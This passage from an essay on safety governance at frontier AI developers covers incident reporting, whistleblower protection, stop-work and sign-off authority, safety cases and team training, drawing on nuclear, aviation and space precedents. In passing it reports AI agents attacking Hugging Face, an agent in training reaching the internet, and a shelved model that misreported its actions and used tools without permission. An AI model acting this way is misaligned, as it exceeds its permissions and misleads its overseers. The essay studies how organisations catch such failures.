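The aviation system also needs expert analysts, a trusted organization to run it, protection for reporters, and someone who acts on the lessons. A developer can provide most of this internally. Like the FAA, it could promise not to punish honest mistakes reported within a few days, while excluding deliberate violations. It could also have a few experienced researchers read every report and tell the reporter within two weeks what they did about it. The promise has to cover bad decisions as well as slips. Pilots usually report their own mistakes, but at an AI developer the model will often have done something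 surprising, and the human mistake will have been to notice it and continue.

A neutral host is harder to arrange. In *Message Incoming* (2024), Croxton, Robusto and colleagues proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, which would be the nearest equivalent to NASA's role. The hub would need staff who understand frontier training, and it would have to lack the power to punish developers. Removing names would protect developers less than it protects airlines, because there are only a dozen or so companies and a description of what a model did might identify its maker. The hub would probably have to publish general lessons and keep most reports private.

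People can't always recognize a hazard in time. Reports help most when several people each see a small part of a problem, as they did at OpenAI, but they can't help when nobody has seen anything, as with the Anthropic incident that went unnoticed from January to August.

Reporting won't delay a launch, so it should survive competition better than most safety programs. Acting on a report may cause delay, however, and legal risk can discourage developers from writing candidly about it afterward. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI before the company's technical report was out. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes how a US senator then sent the company 16 questions. Both inquiries are reasonable, but they give every developer's lawyers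 a reason to advise writing less down. A national reporting system would need legal protection for the reports people submit, without hiding the underlying facts from investigators.

### When the logs hold the near misses

NASA's system relies on people to report near misses because, in 1976, the crew's memory was often the only record of one. At an AI developer, most near misses are recorded in logs that no one has read, so an AI reporting system should differ from the aviation model in several ways.

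Software has to find the candidates. The developer should cap the number that go to human analysts at what they can investigate, or it will repeat the hospitals' mistake on a much larger scale. Analysts should also read a random sample of the logs the software didn't flag, since this is the only way to estimate what it misses.

Each serious near miss also needs an account from the people involved. Logs show that an alert fired on June 27 and that the test continued, but not what the on-call staff thought was happening. A short interview that week, with a promise of no punishment, could have recorded their thinking while memories were fresh and put a mention of the message board in a file that the July responders would search.

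Finally, an analyst should be able to search both kinds of report together and reach someone with the authority to stop a run. A developer could try this with a handful of teams for a few months, and it would cost a few salaries and some computing power. The developer could then test whether warnings reach the person with that authority sooner than before by planting signals, rather than by counting reports.

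## Protecting staff who raise safety concerns

A reporting system works only if people who notice problems speak up. An engineer who thinks a test should stop will usually consider whether saying so could hurt their career and whether anyone would act on it. An engineer who feels safe may still see no point in speaking up, like a nurse whose reports go unanswered. Another may trust managers to fix problems but stay quiet because the last person to complain lost their job.

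Speaking up has to be safe for staff, and it has to lead to change. Most research covers only the first condition, known as psychological safety. Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations, defined it in 1999 as a team's shared belief that its members can safely take interpersonal risks, such as questioning a senior colleague.

### Training people to speak up

In *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) looked for healthcare programs meant to improve psychological safety. They found so few that they added programs about speaking up, and still ended with only 14 studies from almost 9,000 database records. Eleven of the programs taught staff, for example through simulated emergencies or videos. The studies ranged from randomized experiments to descriptions of a few facilitated meetings.

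Five studies reported that staff became better at questioning, challenging or reporting, three had mixed results, and one found no significant change. Five may be too high, because the reviewers counted one study as both improved and mixed, and its questionnaires showed no significant change overall. Only three of the 14 studies measured psychological safety itself.

Attitudes seem easier to change than behavior. In one study, hospital interns watched videos of senior doctors describing how they struggled to speak up early in their careers. The interns became more positive about speaking up to seniors, but did no better in practical exercises. In a randomized experiment with anesthesiologists, training made no significant difference, and only 25% challenged a fellow anesthesiologist in a simulation.

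Some efforts to get staff to speak up had better results. In a randomized trial of teamwork training for resuscitating newborns, trained staff asked more questions and asserted themselves more often in a simulated emergency. In another study, nurses watched a video of senior staff saying they expected nurses to speak up, then planned how they would do it. Their scores for speaking up rose, while a comparison group's didn't. An AI company's chief executive could quickly record a similar video, but employees will judge it by how the company treats the next person who objects.

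Researchers also disagree about how to measure success. One study treated a marked fall in near misses and serious events as a good sign, while another looked for a rise in reported concerns. Both could be right, but a fall in near misses might also mean that staff had stopped reporting them.

### Appointing someone to disagree

A company could try to avoid the problem by making it somebody's job to object, so that nobody would have to risk anything by disagreeing.

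Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this idea with colleagues in experiments published in 2001. They compared people who faced a sincere dissenter with people who faced a devil's advocate, someone the experimenters had assigned to argue the same position. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed the assigned position. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more reasons for the view they already had.

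People can probably dismiss a devil's advocate as playing a part, but assume that a colleague who risks annoying everyone has a reason. These were laboratory discussions with little at stake, so the difference could be larger or smaller in a real release meeting. The finding also applies more to arguments than to evidence. If someone assigned to attack a model finds a way around its safeguards, the flaw is real whatever that person believes.

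Before a release meeting, a developer should find out who has the strongest doubts and ask that person to present them at the meeting. This only works if people are willing to admit their doubts.

### Millstone

Millstone, a nuclear power station in Connecticut, shows how hard it can be to fix a workplace where people are afraid to speak up. Its operator, a subsidiary of Northeast Utilities, had a program for hearing employees' safety concerns. Since 1991, the company's own reviews had found serious problems with how it handled those concerns, including that managers tended to punish people who raised them.

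In its *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported that it had received an average of 42 allegations a year about the Millstone nuclear plant over ten years, a sign that the company's own program wasn't resolving concerns. Employees believed that managers who retaliated weren't properly disciplined. The NRC had confirmed many of the complaints and penalized the company, but the retaliation and poor handling of concerns continued.

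Some of the complaints were serious. George Galatis, an engineer, had objected for years to the way the station moved hot fuel from Unit 1 into its storage pool. In the fall of 1995, an NRC investigation found potential violations in refueling and in cooling the pool. Unit 1 shut down for a planned refueling that November, and by the end of March 1996 the company had also shut down the other two reactors because of faults in safety equipment. In June the NRC ruled that none of the three could restart without the commissioners' permission.

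In October 1996, the NRC added a condition. Before restarting any reactor, the company had to produce a plan for resolving employees' concerns and preventing retaliation, and begin carrying it out. It also had to hire an outside organization to oversee the plan, on these terms:

- The NRC had to approve the organization, and none of its members could have worked on the activities they would oversee.
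- It had full access to the site. It could investigate alleged harassment and survey employees, and it also examined whether contractors felt able to raise concerns.
- It reported to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least every quarter, so managers couldn't soften a report before the regulator saw it.
- The company had to respond to every recommendation.

The company chose Little Harbor Consultants. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) reports that the consultants interviewed employees in the summer of 1997 and again in February 1998. They judged the site on 12 attributes of a strong safety culture, and used these to assess it against four restart criteria that the company had developed. NRC staff did their own checks and concluded that the company was now ranking concerns by their importance to safety, resolving them promptly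 and protecting the identities of those who raised them. The company also had to pass an independent review of the plant's design. Unit 3 restarted in July 1998.

The improvement was uneven. *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999) describes possible retaliation against employees in a valve program in the summer of 1997, while the regulator and the consultants were both watching. But by late 1998, the overwhelming majority of employees said they were willing to raise concerns, and most who had used the company's program said they would use it again. Allegations to the NRC had dropped substantially while employees kept bringing concerns to the company, which suggests that they had started to trust the internal program. If both had dropped, fear would have been a plausible explanation.

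Travers recommended ending the oversight but warned of "some fragility". Commissioner Merrifield voted to end it and cited the company's plans for further independent audits (NRC, *Commissioner Merrifield's Comments on SECY-99-010*, 1999).

The consultants' contract barred them from working for Northeast Utilities for a year after the oversight ended, so that the hope of future work wouldn't soften their reports. When the company asked to keep them on, NRC staff agreed to drop the restriction. The staff had good reason to trust these consultants, but the next overseer may expect the same exception and write gentler reports.

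*NRC recommends $2 million fine for Northeast Utilities after safety violations*, in Modern Power Systems, reported that the NRC had proposed a $2.1 million fine, which would be its largest ever. The lost electricity cost the company far more. Unit 3, which could generate about 1,150 megawatts, was shut for 27 months. If it would otherwise have run at 80% of capacity, the company lost about $540 million of output from that reactor alone, at an assumed price of $30 per megawatt-hour. The company never restarted Unit 1. Much of this cost came from technical faults that would have needed repair even if managers had treated everyone well. But managers might have found the faults sooner and more cheaply by listening.

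Millstone is a single site without a comparison group, and the main evidence of success comes from the agency that ordered the program. Still, years of internal reviews and ordinary penalties had failed, and things improved once the company couldn't sell electricity until it satisfied an outside party. US AI developers don't need an operating license that a regulator could withhold, so a board or a very large customer would have to supply similar pressure.

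### The record at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

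Recent disputes have been less about contracts. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a public thread that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was "acting responsibly". About 100 million people saw the posts within two days, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested.

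Several colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Paddo (2026) notes in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

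The colleagues' replies are better evidence about Anthropic's culture than Coxon's remarks, because he spoke after leaving, while they could still lose their jobs. The replies suggest that at least some senior staff can criticize the company in public. It is harder to tell whether criticism changes the company's decisions, since a chief executive can agree with a critic and change little.

OpenAI's case is more contested. On October 1, 2026, it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

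A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that they followed the company's norms at the time and that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders and kept his managers informed. Wang says she had permission to use an executive's inbox for recruiting, asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and accidentally opened a sensitive email, which she reported within minutes. They ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing.

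OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each dismissed employee had broken policy more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". But the company hadn't disclosed its specific reasons, Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

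Later that month, 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), their letter describes reports that the company checked the three employees' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators. Disappearing messages could be a way to hide a leak or just a habit among people who care about privacy, but they also erase evidence that might have cleared the three employees.

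Outsiders can establish who lost their jobs, what those people had worked on, and what each side says. They can't see the messages, the policies in force at the time, what managers had approved, or how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things. Retaliation would be much more likely if a dozen colleagues had chatted with outsiders in the same way and kept their jobs, while OpenAI's account would look much stronger if the company had always dismissed people for doing so. An independent reviewer with access to the files could probably settle most of this in a few weeks.

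The claim that others are now afraid is also unproven and comes from people with a grievance, but it could be true even if the dismissals were justified. Colleagues who see a guard escort a safety researcher out, and never learn which rule that person broke, may reasonably decide to avoid outside groups altogether.

The House letter also says, citing The New York Times, that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If this third-hand account is right, the employees felt safe enough to speak up, but their warning didn't change anything.

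### Who has leverage

Top AI researchers have bargaining power as individuals because they are hard to replace, whereas refinery workers get most of theirs from unions. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers has pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

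There are signs that this works. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees also say they helped move the company toward supporting state regulation. But executives were also facing a political backlash and might have changed course anyway.

This leverage comes from how much a person's departure would hurt the developer, so some staff have far more of it than others. A junior tester may have little savings, unvested shares and a visa that depends on the job. A contractor who reviews model outputs works for another company, and the developer can end the assignment without firing anyone. Yet these testers and contractors may read the most raw transcripts and be the first to notice something odd. Industrial companies have also often exposed contractors to danger. All 15 people killed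 in BP's Texas City explosion were contractors.

The October dismissals show that even well-known researchers aren't protected. Safety researchers may also have less leverage than colleagues who make models more capable, because losing them is less likely to delay a product.

### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who warn about catastrophic risk or report violations of the act. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger laws, object that the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An on-call engineer who thought OpenAI should stop its test after the June alert would have struggled to show that the danger was that large.

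The law also covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers and all contractors. It protects warnings to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act on them, but not warnings to a nonprofit such as METR. Its main strength is that once an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

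SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously. They must give monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and tell directors about concerns and responses every quarter.

Most other state laws protect only people who report a violation of law, and many of the dangers that worry AI employees aren't illegal. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, includes its own whistleblower protections. As of August 2026, Congress hadn't passed any of these proposals.

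### Anonymous channels, ombuds offices and non-retaliation policies

O'Donovan and McAuliffe's 14 studies don't show what an anonymous channel, an ombuds office or a non-retaliation policy achieves on its own, so the case for using each one at an AI developer has to rest on the five questions.

All three have a plausible mechanism, since people are more likely to speak up if they risk less by doing so. The Millstone case suggests that they need someone independent to judge disputes and a company that has to respond. AI developers have the money and technical staff for this, but most lack an outsider who can insist on a response. Employees can sometimes recognize a hazard in time, as OpenAI's did when they noticed the agents' message board in May, so any reporting channel should accept a vague worry without proof of danger. None of the three will work reliably when a concern threatens a launch,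 because none gives anyone the power to delay it.

A **non-retaliation policy** is the easiest of the three to adopt, but it protects staff the least on its own. Millstone's managers punished people who raised concerns for years, even though the company had a program for hearing those concerns. The policy would be much more effective if someone outside management had to review any plan to dismiss or demote a person who raised a concern in the past year. The reviewer would check how the company had treated others who broke the same rule. This wouldn't protect anyone guilty of real misconduct. A reviewer's finding would also have been a better answer from OpenAI in October than asking people to trust it.

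An anonymous channel is worth having even where the law doesn't require one, mainly for junior staff and contractors, so contractors should have access to it. Anonymity offers weak protection in a small team, because if only four people saw a test result, their manager can probably guess who reported it. The channel should let an investigator ask follow-up questions without learning the person's identity, because a first message often leaves out something important.

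An **ombuds office**, where a neutral official hears concerns in confidence, is the most promising option if the company gives it enough power. Traditionally, an ombuds can listen, advise and mediate, but can't make anyone act. A developer should have the office report to the board, give it access to logs and to people who understand them, and require a written answer to any serious concern before a release. It could also follow Millstone's example by barring the ombuds from other paid work for the company for a year after leaving.

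A developer should expect modest results from these measures, but it can check those results with little effort using a version of the planted-signal drill. Volunteers could submit realistic concerns through each route, some from contractors' accounts and some in the week before a launch, and time each response.

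## Authority to stop training or delay a release

An ombuds office can require a written answer to a concern, but the launch can go ahead once the answer arrives. Some industries have gone further by letting any worker halt a dangerous job, giving safety staff the power to withhold approval, or forbidding an activity until someone has argued in writing that it is safe. The evidence that these powers reduce harm is limited. Most of it comes from case studies of accidents, which can show how a safeguard failed but not how many other accidents it prevented.

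### Stop-work authority

Stop-work authority lets anyone on a job halt it if they see a danger, whatever their rank or employer. US regulators made it compulsory on offshore oil and gas facilities in 2013. Under their rule, the person in charge must bring the work to a safe stop, and nobody may punish the worker who asked. One designated person on the facility then decides when the danger has passed and must record the decision to resume. A manager can therefore overrule a junior worker's objection, but only after the work has stopped.

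In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. The rig's owner, Transocean, had already told every worker to interrupt unsafe work. A few hours before the explosion, a pressure test gave strong signs that the well wasn't sealed, but the crew settled on a harmless explanation and carried on. Authority to stop work doesn't help if everyone who has it persuades themselves that the situation is normal. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar judgment in June 2026, when they advised that a test could continue after a security alert.

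The authority can also weaken if no one uses it. If colleagues tease the first person who stops a job over a false alarm, the next person will hesitate. If a site does thousands of risky jobs a year and never records a stop, its workers are probably afraid to use the authority or have forgotten they have it.

AI developers have an advantage here because staff can usually restart a training run from a saved copy of the model. But stopping is still expensive. In a hypothetical run on 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a three-hour stop for a false alarm would waste $600,000. Few engineers will stop a run on a hunch unless the company has told them beforehand that it accepts such losses.

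OpenAI has built much of what it needs to stop research jobs quickly. Its *Control Room* describes a central halt system that covers every research job that generates model output and cuts off the output even if the system itself fails. 日本時事新聞 reports that the stop works whether or not researchers built one into their own programs, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Automatic stops are valuable because a tired engineer doesn't have to justify them. In all other cases, OpenAI still has to decide which employees can order a halt and who can lift it.

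### NASA's independent technical authority

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers turned them down. Columbia broke apart during reentry on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the normal requirement is to prove that it is safe. NASA's safety staff also depended on the shuttle program for their funding. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver of those requirements. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

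Over the next two years, NASA set up the authority. The chief engineer gave selected engineers formal power, each over a particular system or specialty, and a program manager who wanted a waiver in that area needed that engineer's agreement.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to support the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They put their objection on record but accepted the decision, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely that July.

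The authority had some effect even though it didn't stop the launch. In 2003 the engineers' worries never properly reached the top, but in 2006 the administrator, Griffin, heard a clear refusal, gave his reasons in public and took responsibility for the choice. A safety function probably can't achieve much more than that when someone above it has the final say. The safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right, because risky launches usually succeed.

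The later flights also don't show that the authority worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 missions, and it then flew 22 more without losing another. If the risk hadn't changed, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been (111/113)²², or about 68%. NASA also modified the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so even a longer safe record would have had several possible explanations.

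In 2005, Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, and her colleagues simulated how the new authority might develop. In about three quarters of the simulations, it stayed effective for a long time. In the rest, it did well at first and then collapsed. Early success contributed to the collapse, because safety seemed less urgent once problems became rare, and the authority gradually lost influence and good people. The proportions depend on the modelers' assumptions, but the process is plausible, since a department with few visible problems can lose its budget.

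By 2006 NASA was moving the authority to senior engineers at its field centers, who kept a separate reporting line to the chief engineer. Those engineers were closer to the work and so more likely to spot trouble, but they had to get along with the people whose waiver requests they might refuse.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod

After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The regulator had to accept an operator's safety case before the operator could run the platform, so managers couldn't simply overrule a rejection. The method needs people who know the system well to write the safety case, and a reviewer with the expertise, time and power to reject it.

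The Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, also had a safety case. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had most likely reached a very hot pipe. This danger had existed in the aircraft for decades. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished the safety case only the year before the fire, and it should have identified the danger.

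Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, which prepared it, left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the safety case without properly checking the reports. Most of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, so the project became a form-filling exercise.

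Safety cases tend to decay in this way when everyone already knows the answer. They also get longer and fall out of date as the system changes. Haddon-Cave wanted short documents that the people operating the aircraft could understand and use. Leveson reviewed the literature in 2011 and found plenty of advice on writing safety cases but almost no data on whether they work. She warned that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and proposed making them look for ways it could be dangerous.

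Kroll and colleagues describe a related error at Boeing, which argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record on a military tanker was enough to justify using it on the 737 MAX. The two versions differed in important ways, and fatal crashes followed. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it relied on the record of last year's model to show that a more capable one would behave well.

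In September 2026, OpenAI proposed structured safety documentation for frontier training runs and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This is a fair description of the problem, but a developer can't base a decision to stop a run on a safety case that doesn't exist yet.

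In a safety case for a training run, a company might claim that the model can't cause serious harm outside the company. It might argue that the model has no route to the internet, and that monitoring would catch it in time if it found one. A good reviewer would check both parts of the argument, then ask whether a single failure could defeat both. If one faulty setting could open a connection and turn off the monitoring, the company would have much less protection than it claimed.

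### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times between July and October 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It allowed runs to resume only after examining each type of work. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, which gave staff time to strengthen and attack their own research environments. The largest planned run was still on hold, and the company reported "great cost and delays" to its research.

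OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks because employees had seen failures that its existing tests missed. Staff turned those failures into new tests and improved the monitoring before restoring limited access. This is a sensible way to end a pause because it gives the company a better test for the next model.

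The third pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. It followed the near miss in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers, according to 日本時事新聞.

During that pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch within days or weeks. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, reports Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was more capable than its predecessors, but it was less honest than the previous one about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships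 to users, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The timing was awkward because OpenAI was about to hold its developer conference and had no new model to show.

The shelved release is better evidence of a working veto than the pauses are, because a company that has just broken into someone else's computers has strong reasons to stop, whatever its safety culture. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even though the model hadn't caused a public disaster and releasing it would have brought immediate commercial benefits. Still, OpenAI was under intense scrutiny, and outsiders can't tell whether Jain could have blocked the launch alone or had to persuade the chief executive. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

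Under *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before internal use and again before external release. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. These reviews give staff more chances to say no, but the same people still make the final decision.

In July, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety team would report to the new vice president.

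OpenAI also disputes the Financial Times report that it broke up its preparedness team at the end of July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the company says its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. In both accounts, senior people are responsible for separate risks. Constantin is concerned that no single team now looks at all the risks together, though OpenAI could reply that Jain does.

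Whether the safety team can refuse something its boss wants matters more than whether "disbanded" is the right word. An executive responsible for both research and safety has to trade one against the other, usually in private. The Columbia board wanted to avoid this. OpenAI might argue that safety staff who work alongside researchers learn about problems sooner. Its decision to shelve a model two months after the merger counts in its favor, but one decision in an unusually tense month isn't enough to show that the arrangement works.

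### Other developers

The clearest public refusals at other developers mostly concern access to a finished model. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy came fairly close to requiring two signatures, since the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the main decisions together. But the officer, Jared Kaplan, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he was hardly independent of research.

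Google withheld its image generator Imagen in 2022, and Meta withheld its speech generator Voicebox in 2023, both citing possible misuse. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework assigns certain risk decisions to internal councils. In its own framework, Meta promises to stop developing a model if it poses a critical risk that the company can't reduce. xAI restricted its chatbot Grok in July 2025, after it had already posted antisemitic messages. None of these decisions stopped a frontier training run, so they provide little evidence about whether safety staff at these companies could stop one.

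### A failed test five days before launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Monday, and its rules allow no more than 1 unauthorized action in 100 test runs. On the Wednesday before, the model takes 4 unauthorized actions in 100 runs.

If the safety lead can only advise, a company can release a model that repeatedly failed a test without anyone lying or openly overruling the lead. For example, after the first failure, the lead writes a memo recommending a delay. The head of product replies that the test is artificial and that monitoring would catch any trouble, either of which may be true. Engineers make a small change after each failure, and the model passes on the third retest. The chief executive reads in a summary that the model "passed after mitigation" and approves the launch.

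But if the changes did nothing and the model's true rate of unauthorized actions is still 3%, the model has about a 19% chance of passing any one test by luck. Over three retests, it has a roughly 47% chance (1 − 0.81³) of passing at least once, so a pass would give the executive only weak evidence that the changes worked.

If the safety lead must sign off on the launch, the head of product has to persuade the lead before it can go ahead. The lead asks the engineers to explain the failures and fix the cause, then has a separate team run a larger test and report every attempt. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, the testers need about 300 runs without a failure. They can't finish by Monday, so the company postpones the launch. The chief executive can still overrule the lead, but must send the board written reasons before the release.

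Requiring the lead's signature makes delay the default. Confusion or exhaustion then makes a delay more likely, whereas it would make a launch more likely if the lead could only advise. The requirement also puts the burden of proof back on those who want to launch. NASA's managers had reversed that burden before Columbia was lost, so engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

Requiring a safety lead's signature before a release can also become less effective over time. A lead who has refused twice this year may feel unable to refuse again, and may sign on conditions that nobody later checks. A bonus tied to the launch date would add to the pressure to sign. Other staff may also take less care if they think safety is now the lead's job. The company should keep a record of refusals, overrides and unmet conditions, and the board should read it.

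### Which powers to adopt

All of these powers could plausibly prevent harm by giving people time to understand a danger. They require experts who can see the raw results and whose pay and careers don't depend on the decision. AI developers have the experts, but most of them work for the people they would have to refuse. A developer can partly fix this by giving the safety lead a separate budget and direct access to the board, and by letting only the board remove the lead.

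The main difficulty with stop-work authority is that staff must recognize a hazard in time to act on it. A required signature works somewhat better for strange results, because the lead can refuse to sign until someone explains them, but it does not help with a danger that no test reveals. Any of these powers can fail to stop a launch if the chief executive is determined enough to proceed, and rivals' releases will add to the temptation.

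A frontier AI developer should adopt the required signature first, and apply it before large training runs, internal use and release. Stop-work authority is also worth having and should cover contractors, although staff will probably use it rarely. Safety cases are worth writing if they are short and a skilled reviewer is paid to find their flaws. The case studies support moderate confidence that a required signature would change some launch decisions if the signer is really free to refuse, but only low confidence that it would prevent a catastrophe.

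## Team training and leadership feedback

Even a safety lead with the power to block a release has to hear about a problem before acting on it. Team training and feedback to supervisors can help problems reach the safety lead by changing how people talk to each other at work. Both are among the easiest safety programs to copy because they cost little and don't take power away from anyone.

### Team training in surgery

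In 2006, the US Veterans Health Administration began training surgical teams across its hospitals. Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, nurses, anesthesia staff and technicians could train together. They learned methods adapted from airline crews, such as challenging a colleague over a safety risk. They also learned to hold a briefing before each operation and a debriefing after it, both guided by a checklist. Coaches phoned each hospital four times over the following year.

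Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, compared 74 hospitals that had received the training with 34 that hadn't yet. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell 18% in the trained hospitals and 7% in the others, though the 7% fall could easily have been due to chance.

The mechanism is believable. During briefings, teams discovered that a patient was taking blood thinners, or that the right implant size wasn't available. During debriefings, they reported problems such as broken instruments, which the hospital could fix before the next operation.

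However, the 18% probably overstates the training's effect. The health system didn't randomize the order of training. Regional directors ranked their preferred dates partly by how ready their hospitals were, so better-organized hospitals may have gone first. The trained hospitals also started with more deaths, 17 per 1,000 operations compared with 15, and both groups ended at 14, so some of the extra improvement could be regression to the mean. Before adjustment, the decline in the trained hospitals was about two and a half times as large as in the others. When the researchers matched hospitals with similar starting points, it was about one and a half times as large.

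Deaths also fell by about 0.5 per 1,000 operations for each extra quarter a hospital spent in the program. This suggests the year of coaching mattered, although hospitals that started early may have been better run anyway.

Other results are less encouraging. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a systematic review, describes a randomized trial in which deaths fell both with and without team training. The difference between the groups was not significant, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm. In another study in the review, the death rate fell from 2.7% to 1% nine months after training, then rose to 1.5% a year later. Training probably can save surgical patients, but hospitals shouldn't expect the benefit of one-time training to last.

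### Feedback to supervisors

Dov Zohar, who has studied safety climate since 1980, has spent years testing the idea that workers judge how much safety matters from what their supervisor says day to day. On this view, a safety program should try to change those conversations.

The strongest test is a randomized experiment at a company that builds large metal structures. In *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, Zohar and Polachek (2014) randomly chose 13 of the company's 26 supervisors to receive feedback. One of the 13 refused because he was about to retire, so the researchers swapped his team with one from the comparison group.

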